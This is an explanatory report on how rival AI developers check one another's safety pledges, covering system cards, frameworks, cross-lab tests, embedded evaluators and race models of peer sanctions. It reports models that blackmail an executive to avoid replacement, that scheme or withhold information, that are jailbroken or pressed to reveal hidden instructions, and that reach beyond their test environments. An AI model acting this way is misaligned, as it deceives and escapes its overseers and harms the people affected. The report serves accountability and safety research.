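# How rival AI developers police each other's safety commitments

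## The safety promises AI developers have made and who checks them

In July 2025, Al-Sibai reported for the website Futurism that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, for publishing no safety research on its chatbot Grok. This is an example of rival monitoring, in which a company or its staff check a competitor's safety conduct and act on what they find. Rivals can take on this role in AI because mostly nobody in particular is responsible for checking. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report what they find. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which a company makes openly to a government or to the public, and breaking one carries no legal penalty of its own.

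The promises mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is one of the two main kinds of document that outsiders can use to learn how a developer handles safety. The developer publishes it with a model to report the model's capabilities, the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it added. A reader can learn from a good card whether the developer tested, for example, how much the model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, what the result was, and what the developer did about it. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) called the card an industry standard, so its absence from the Grok 4 launch stood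 out.

The developer picks the tests, writes the card and decides when to release it, so a card can also be late or lack detail. Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool, and that critics found Meta's report on its Llama 4 models short and lacking in detail.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. It applies to the company's models in general, including future ones. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers the policies of three companies. All three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were not good enough. They also provided for tests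 that try to draw out a model's full abilities, typically during training and before and after deployment. The companies said only that they intended to explore outside oversight. They can revise their policies, so anyone who alleges a breach has to know which version was in force at the time.

If a company promises in its framework to test every major model for dangerous biological knowledge, and the card for its latest model has no such result, an outsider can ask the company about that specific test. The outsider needs the framework to know whether the company promised the test, and the card to tell whether it took place.

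### What the companies promised

Developers have made their main promises on three occasions, and the list of names changed each time.

| Pledge | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | First 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
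| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments in the 2023 pledge brokered by President Joe Biden's administration. Companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find flaws), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

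Companies have committed to publishing a report on every significant new public release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, important limits on the model's performance, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

The weak point is the phrase "within scope". In July 2023 it covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so on a literal reading a developer whose new model comes second owes no report. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to whether a model is more powerful than the company's own most advanced one, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That test is much easier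 to apply, and it also covers developers that trail the leaders.

Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the 16 signatories on their public record, likewise concluded that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. They add that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof of compliance. A company might protect its model weights very well without disclosing it, and an outside critic could not distinguish it from a company that had done nothing.

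The 2023 White House commitments have no penalty for a breach either. The White House presented them as an interim step before binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. After the Biden administration, which had obtained the commitments, left office, the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

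xAI was not among the companies that made the 2023 commitments. It did join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The wording survives in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by February 2025.

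The central promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, a company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The UK government had already encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, according to its paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

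The Seoul text is looser about system cards than the 2023 one. The signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, including publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but that item does not specify that reports should include safety evaluations or adversarial test results. They also promised public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides, at least at first, whether an exception applies. A critic who accuses xAI of breaking its word over a missing card therefore has less precise wording to quote than a critic of Google does.

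Under the Seoul commitments, the companies mostly check themselves. They agreed to maintain internal accountability arrangements and to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsider takes part. The commitments specify no consequence for a breach.

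The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is built around audits. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which some reports list as SpaceX, another Musk company.

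Each company accepted four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
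4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

All of that reporting stays inside the company. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the signatories appear free to choose their own evaluators and have no obligation to publish the findings. A competitor would therefore learn less from a company that fully kept the accord than from one that kept the 2023 promise on reporting. The competitor might still learn something in private, since the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

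The companies had a large role in writing the accord's text. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites accounts from Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

The accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the text does leave open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

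Target dates followed on 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal monitoring team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. These pledges are voluntary too, and they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. In January, a rival or a reporter will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but may not be able to learn what the auditor found.

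### Who could do the checking

Governments do some of the checking. Google gave earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Safety Institute for testing, but it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in 2025 whether British or American government evaluators had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to Trump asking for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". All of these checks depend on the companies'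 cooperation. California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026.

Outside evaluators can see more than the public can. Some are auditors that a company hires for a defined job, while others are embedded in the company with access similar to a staff member's. In both cases the company usually controls the terms, and if it also pays, the evaluator has a reason to keep it happy. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

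Nonprofits and academics mostly rely on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) grades developers. Graders of this kind can compare the whole industry on one scale, but they are slow. The institute finished scoring in early July 2025, so its grades did not cover Grok 4, which researchers at competing companies were criticising that same month.

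Journalists are quicker, and they can question a company and publish its answer or report that it gave none. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April 2025 that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming"; a week later they reported that there was still no card. But reporters depend on other people to explain what a missing test means, and on employees to tell them what happened inside the company.

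A developer's employees may know the most, but they also have the most to lose by speaking. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in its index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI did so only after media reports exposed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit criticism of the company.

Competitors have expertise that few of these other checkers can match. Their staff build the same kind of model and run the same kinds of test, so they know what a serious evaluation involves and how much time and money it takes. They are well placed to notice when a long card contains little substance. Unlike academic graders, competitors also have a direct stake in the outcome. If a rival skips its tests and ships a month earlier, the companies that did the tests are at a disadvantage, and if the rival's model then causes an accident,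 the public and Congress may well blame the whole industry.

That same stake is a conflict of interest. A company can gain customers and staff by embarrassing a rival, whether or not its accusation is sound, so listeners have to discount what it says, and it is hard to know by how much. A competitor also has no official authority to demand documents or order anyone to stop. It has usually signed similar promises itself, so accusing a rival draws attention to its own record.

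It also matters whether a company or an individual employee is speaking. A company acts officially when it publishes tests of a rival's model under its own name, files a complaint or supports a bill. Its management has approved the act and will have to answer for it. Researchers who post on social media speak for themselves, even if readers notice the employer's name first. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, was one of xAI's critics in 2025. Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition", Al-Sibai reported. A researcher in that position has a professional reputation apart from the employer's, which is some reason to take the criticism as sincere. But the post doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, including the standard that its employee is asking xAI to meet. The company can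 benefit from the post, ignore it or disown it. Chief executives are harder to classify, since few people will treat what Amodei or Musk says about a rival as a purely private opinion.

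## What a rival can observe from outside

xAI's critics in July 2025 had an easy lapse to spot, since anyone could see that Grok 4 had come out without a system card. Most safety promises are harder to check. A competitor could study another company for a year without learning whether a thief could copy its model weights. The table sorts the main promises by how much a competitor can find out without inside help.

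| Promise | How visible a breach is | What a competitor can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework, or a system card with a new model | Plainly visible | Look for the document and note its date |
| Report the results of safety tests | Mostly visible | Read the card for missing results |
| Release only models that resist misuse and follow their developer's rules | Testable | Buy access and run tests |
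| Carry out the safety tests properly | Mostly hidden | Judge from what the developer published about its methods |
| Protect model weights from theft | Hidden | Wait for news of a theft |
| Control unreleased models that staff use internally | Hidden | Wait for someone to disclose an incident |

Because rivals observe from outside, their monitoring probably skews towards published documents. A company that publishes a model card with little detail can expect criticism within days, while one with poor security may receive none until something goes wrong.

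### Missing and thin documents

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had published about their leading models. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models was 122 pages long, OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini about 32, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro 17. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3, and xAI's announcement of the model reported no safety evaluations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published a 22-page technical report on its R1 model that did not cover safety evaluations. DeepSeek is not among the signatories listed in the previous section, so a critic could call this bad practice but not a breach of those pledges.

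Developers can also dispute whether a report is late. Google planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available, and it called the current version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview. To call that report overdue, a critic first had to argue that a preview counts as a release.

A competitor's specialists can use the details in a card to assess how well a developer tested its model. Anthropic listed how many hacking challenges it had set Claude Opus 4 in each category, including 15 on attacking websites and 22 on cryptography, so people who build such tests can judge whether the set was a serious one. Meta wrote that it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks, but it didn't give any numbers or describe the tests. A specialist at another company would notice the omission but couldn't tell how much testing Meta had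 done.

### Scoring companies on public evidence

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models or restricts access to model weights to staff who need it. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

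The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary, with 11 companies scoring zero, but 23% in their detailed results. The difference is due to one company, the data-analysis firm Palantir, which they give zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that would reassure an outsider.

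A zero means only that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments never obliged the companies to publish evidence, and the researchers excluded leaks and press reports. A zero is hardest to interpret for weight security, because a company that described its defences in full would be helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had published something adequate for every indicator, so the others could probably say more without harm.

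A point also doesn't prove good conduct. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images had by far the highest average score, 92%, largely because companies without models that generate sound or images got the points automatically. More generally, the researchers took companies at their word, so a company could raise its score by describing its practices better on its website.

The scores are a better guide to what companies choose to disclose than to whether they keep their promises. All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but only five had reported safety evaluations. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Public evidence can't show whether members keep their promises better or just document them better. The Forum also gives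 its members a private channel for information about risks, so a member may know things about a rival that academics don't.

A low score is weak grounds for accusing a company, but a competitor can use it to ask whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats and, if so, why it has published nothing about it.

### How one developer tests another's model

A released model is much easier to examine than the company behind it. Developers sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its answers. A competitor can buy this access, run its own safety tests, grade the answers with human reviewers or another AI, and compare them with its own models' answers. It normally tests the model with the seller's safeguards, such as filters, in place, and it can't inspect the weights.

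In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. Both published their results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that these would not interfere with the tests.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API and set the results beside those of four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It looked at four kinds of behaviour:

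- **Following the right instructions.** A developer who builds on a model gives it standing instructions, which users shouldn't be able to override. In one test OpenAI hid a password in those instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. When users pressed a model over several turns to break its instructions, the Claude models held out best, slightly ahead of o3.
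- **Resisting jailbreaks**, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. Here the Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Avoiding false statements.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more things up.
- **Scheming**, in which a model covertly works against what its developer or user wants. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse with its step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off, and o4-mini was similarly weak.

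Anthropic ran its tests on the same four OpenAI models. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic found no extreme misbehaviour in any model. It judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. It was more concerned about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini than about comparable Claude models, especially about their willingness to help with harmful requests.

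OpenAI wrote afterwards that it was critical for AI labs to "hold each other accountable". But the two companies called the exchange a pilot, and no second one of the same kind seems to have followed by December 2026.

Developers have continued to run tests that don't need a competitor's agreement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where a model facing replacement could, for example, blackmail an executive. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 was among the models that chose blackmail most often. In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, tested whether models would deliberately withhold or distort information that mattered to a task, and found problems in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

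In summer 2026, Anthropic ran new stress tests on its own models and those of five rivals: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The 14 models it named included six of its own, along with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. These tests are the closest thing to a repeat of the 2025 exchange, but Anthropic alone chose the scenarios and reported the results.

### Whether to trust a competitor's tests

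The tester chooses the tests, which can bias a comparison unintentionally. For the conversations in which users press a model to break its instructions, OpenAI used prompts that its testers had developed against particular models and replayed them word for word on the others. Because the prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, they favoured Claude, and OpenAI expected it to do well. A less scrupulous company could search for prompts that break a competitor's model, try the same prompts on its own, and publish the impressive gap in a table that would look just as scientific.

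Grading is another source of error. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models initially scored lower than o3, but did about as well once the researchers accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. A company has more reason to look for such mistakes when its own model has done badly than when a rival's has.

Testers also know their own models better. OpenAI warned that differences in access and familiarity ruled out exact comparisons. According to the unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, its set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. If a competitor's model fails, the cause may be the model or an awkward test environment, and the model's developer is often best placed to tell which. That is a good reason to let the developer see the results and reply before publication.

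Selective publication worries me less in a joint exercise than elsewhere, one might say, but it needs care.

 

A company that tests rivals' models on its own has no duty to publish, so it can withhold results that favor a competitor. In the joint exercise, each company knew that the other was also publishing, and both reported tests in which their own models did worse. Those results are the most believable, since neither company had a reason to invent them. The companies still had some commercial interest in the exercise. VentureBeat reported that they expected it to help businesses choose between models, and OpenAI, which had launched GPT-5 a few weeks earlier, began its report with GPT-5's improvements over the models that Anthropic had tested.

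Outsiders don't have to trust the tester as much if they can rerun the tests themselves. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test situations for other models. A competitor that dislikes a result from Petri can therefore try to reproduce it.

Even a fair test may not show that a developer broke a promise. Anthropic described its 2026 work as a search for misbehaviour under controlled conditions, and OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that its deliberately difficult tests did not directly represent behaviour in the real world. A competitor can show that a model will scheme in a simulation, but that is a breach only if the developer made a commitment specific enough to rule it out.

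### What evaluators inside the company can see

Testing a finished model also misses what happened before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A competitor with an API account cannot see these procedures or the earlier stages of development.

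Some outside evaluators now get access that rivals lack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, so a rival would have found little in the report to use against another company.

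Anthropic then began to embed evaluators, who work inside the company for a time. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require redactions.

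METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so the redactions were meant to keep evidence from rivals.

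In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A competitor can read that judgement and quote it against Anthropic, but it can't check it and could hardly have reached it from outside.

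OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by reward | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
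| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, through analysis of model internals | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers thought the access given to assessors fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work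 and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agreed with the critics in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish. It can't include something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A competitor that finds a flaw through ordinary paid access has no such agreement, so it can often publish sooner and in more detail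 about the little it can see.

Independent groups that test released models from outside can see much the same things as a competitor, but they have no rival product to sell. They can run the same tests on every company's models and publish their methods. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But outside testers miss what a competitor misses, including unreleased models and security.

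Embedded evaluators may make some of the hidden promises a little easier to police, even when they can't publish their evidence. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement. A competitor can see a disclosed refusal and ask about it as easily as about a missing system card.

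## When it pays a company to call out a rival

A competitor that notices a missing system card, or reads that a developer refused an assessor's request, still has to decide whether to say anything. Criticism takes effort and may bring trouble. If the rival becomes more careful, every developer benefits, including those that kept quiet. The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have modelled this problem as a race between AI developers. Their numbers help show when a company would want a rival punished, and when it would accept the burden of punishing the rival itself.

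### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers competing over W rounds to dominate an area of AI. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost c and limit it to one step, or skips them, which costs nothing and lets it move s steps, where s is greater than 1. Both also sell what they have built so far, splitting a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, which they share if they finish together.

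Leaving the prize aside, each developer earns the following per round:

- If both are careful, each gets b/2 − c.
- If only one is careful, it gets b/(s+1) − c and the other gets sb/(s+1).
- If both cut corners, each gets b/2.

Han and colleagues mostly set the benefit that two developers split at b = 4, the cost of safety at c = 1, and the speed of a developer who cuts corners at s = 1.5, compared with 1 for a careful developer. Two careful developers get 2 each, pay 1 for safety and keep 1. If one of them cuts corners, they split the benefit in proportion to their speeds, so the careful one gets 4/2.5 = 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for safety, while the other gets 2.4. If both cut corners, each gets 2.

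With these payoffs, a developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival also cuts corners. Private and common interest don't yet conflict, because both developers also do better when both cut corners (2 each) than when both are careful (1 each). Safety becomes worthwhile because of the risk of disaster, which these payoffs leave out.

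In the paper's main example of a short race, the prize B is 10,000 and a careful developer needs W = 100 rounds to finish. Two careful developers finish together and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. A corner-cutter racing a careful rival finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round. Two corner-cutters share it, at 75 per round each. However, a developer that has skipped precautions throughout loses everything with probability p_r, the disaster risk. The table gives the resulting average payoffs per round for risks of 60% and 90%, which Han and colleagues use as examples, and for a low risk of 10%.

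| A developer's position | Market income only | With prize, 10% risk | With prize, 60% risk | With prize, 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, with a careful rival | 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Careful, with a corner-cutting rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cutting corners, with a careful rival | 2.4 | 137.2 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Cutting corners, with a corner-cutting rival | 2 | 69.3 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

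### Where private and common interest part

At 10% risk, both developers are better off if both cut corners, each getting a payoff of 69.3 instead of 51. Han and colleagues call the range where this holds the innovation zone. It extends up to a risk of 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 when s is 1.5. At 90% risk, a developer with a careful rival would lose most of its payoff by cutting corners, so it needs little policing. This compliance zone starts at a risk of 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78 with the same s.

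The dilemma zone lies between the innovation and compliance zones. At 60% risk, for example, a developer with a careful rival gets 61 by cutting corners and 51 by being careful. If the rival cuts corners, the developer gets 30.8 by doing the same and 0.6 by being careful. So both cut corners and get 30.8 each, though they would each get 51 if both were careful. Sanctions make sense only in this zone. In the innovation zone they would push developers into a choice that leaves them all worse off, and in the compliance zone they would change nothing.

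Han and colleagues assume a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. The upper limit of 0.78 is the point above which being careful works better than cutting corners against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. Their payoffs imply that between about 0.67 and 0.78, a developer that was certain its rival would be careful would do best to be careful too, and cuts corners only because it can't be certain. In that range, being able to see a rival's safety work might serve in place of a sanction.

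Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone, which runs from 0.33 to 0.94 with five teams, because it is more likely that at least one of them will cut corners and win. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a careless developer's disaster hurts its careful rival too. In a short race this didn't move the zones, because a careful developer that is losing has only its small market income left to lose.

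In the model, developers fail to keep each other in line by matching each other's conduct. A developer that starts out careful and copies its rival from the second round is already half a step behind, and the rival wins the prize.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without sanctions. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop in a race with no finish line, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is high enough, the leading firm pauses in its own interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can last. But restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, as frontier developers can, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

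There is also some evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants in an online race with the payoffs 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 and a smaller prize. Their preregistered predictions failed. People cut corners about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to cut corners if their opponent had done so in the previous round. When the two were level and the player had been careful in that round, the odds of cutting corners were more than 80% higher if the opponent had cut them. This is only an exploratory correlation, so it needs replicating. The players also had no way to punish each other.

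### What a sanction does in the model

A peer sanction is a penalty that one competitor imposes on another for unsafe conduct, usually at some loss to itself. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modeled it as a loss of speed in the AI race. A punisher always takes safety precautions. If its rival skipped them in the previous round, the punisher slows the rival down and loses some speed of its own. Their examples of sanctions include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, and refusing to share or collaborate.

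Suppose the sanction lowers the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the target's by 1. From the second round on, the careful developer that imposed it moves at 0.7 and the corner-cutter at 0.5. The careful developer needs about 141 more rounds to finish and the corner-cutter needs 197, so the careful developer now wins the prize. The share of safe developers rises most with sanctions like this one, which slow the punisher a little and the target a lot.

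Now suppose that both lose 1 unit of speed. The punisher stops completely and the corner-cutter slows to 0.5. The corner-cutter still wins, but after 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 50 per round to it instead of 150. Under Han and colleagues' formula, the risk at which punishers gain the upper hand over corner-cutters falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. If both lose at least 1.5, neither ever finishes, and punishers have the upper hand throughout the dilemma zone.

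Punishment works in that last result, even though it ruins the punisher's own chances in the race, because punishers still earn 51 when they meet each other, whereas a corner-cutter that meets a punisher earns nothing. Over time, more developers therefore copy the punishers. This depends on many developers meeting many different rivals, but a frontier developer has only a handful of rivals. It would also be rash to assume that a company would halt its own work so that others might later copy its principles.

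*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe development, and so less need for sanctions, when a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. That pattern may describe the wider AI industry, but probably not the frontier developers, nearly all of which compete with one another.

In the example where both sides lose 1, a punisher facing a corner-cutter earns about −1 per round, because it sells nothing and still pays for safety, while an equally careful developer that never punishes earns 0.6. Leaving punishment to others while sharing the benefit is called second-order free riding, and it undermines the arrangement. Once punishers have driven out the corner-cutters, careful developers that never punish do exactly as well as punishers, so nothing stops them from becoming common. Corner-cutters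 can then return with little risk of punishment. Han and colleagues find this cycle in the part of the dilemma zone where sanctions work.

### Rewards, and sanctions that do harm

A developer can also reward a careful rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, though this slows the developer itself somewhat. Rewards have an even worse free-rider problem, because a careful developer that accepts them and gives none always does better than one that gives them. Rewarders therefore stay rare, but they still help because they can displace corner-cutters before being displaced by careful developers that give no rewards.

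In the dilemma zone, sanctions mostly do at least as well as rewards. The exception is a reward that slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient by much more. In one example at 75% risk, a reward that slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3 leaves fewer corner-cutters than a sanction of the same size. When Han and colleagues let developers use both, punishers displaced rewarders.

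Rewards have a clearer advantage when the risk is low. At 10% risk, developers earn most if everyone moves fast, and rewards don't prevent that. An effective sanction that burdens the punisher little prevents it, because the punisher can slow a fast rival enough to beat it. Other developers then copy the punisher, so sanctions can suppress beneficial innovation in the model. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's danger is unknown, and that sanctions are the stronger one once the danger is clearly high.

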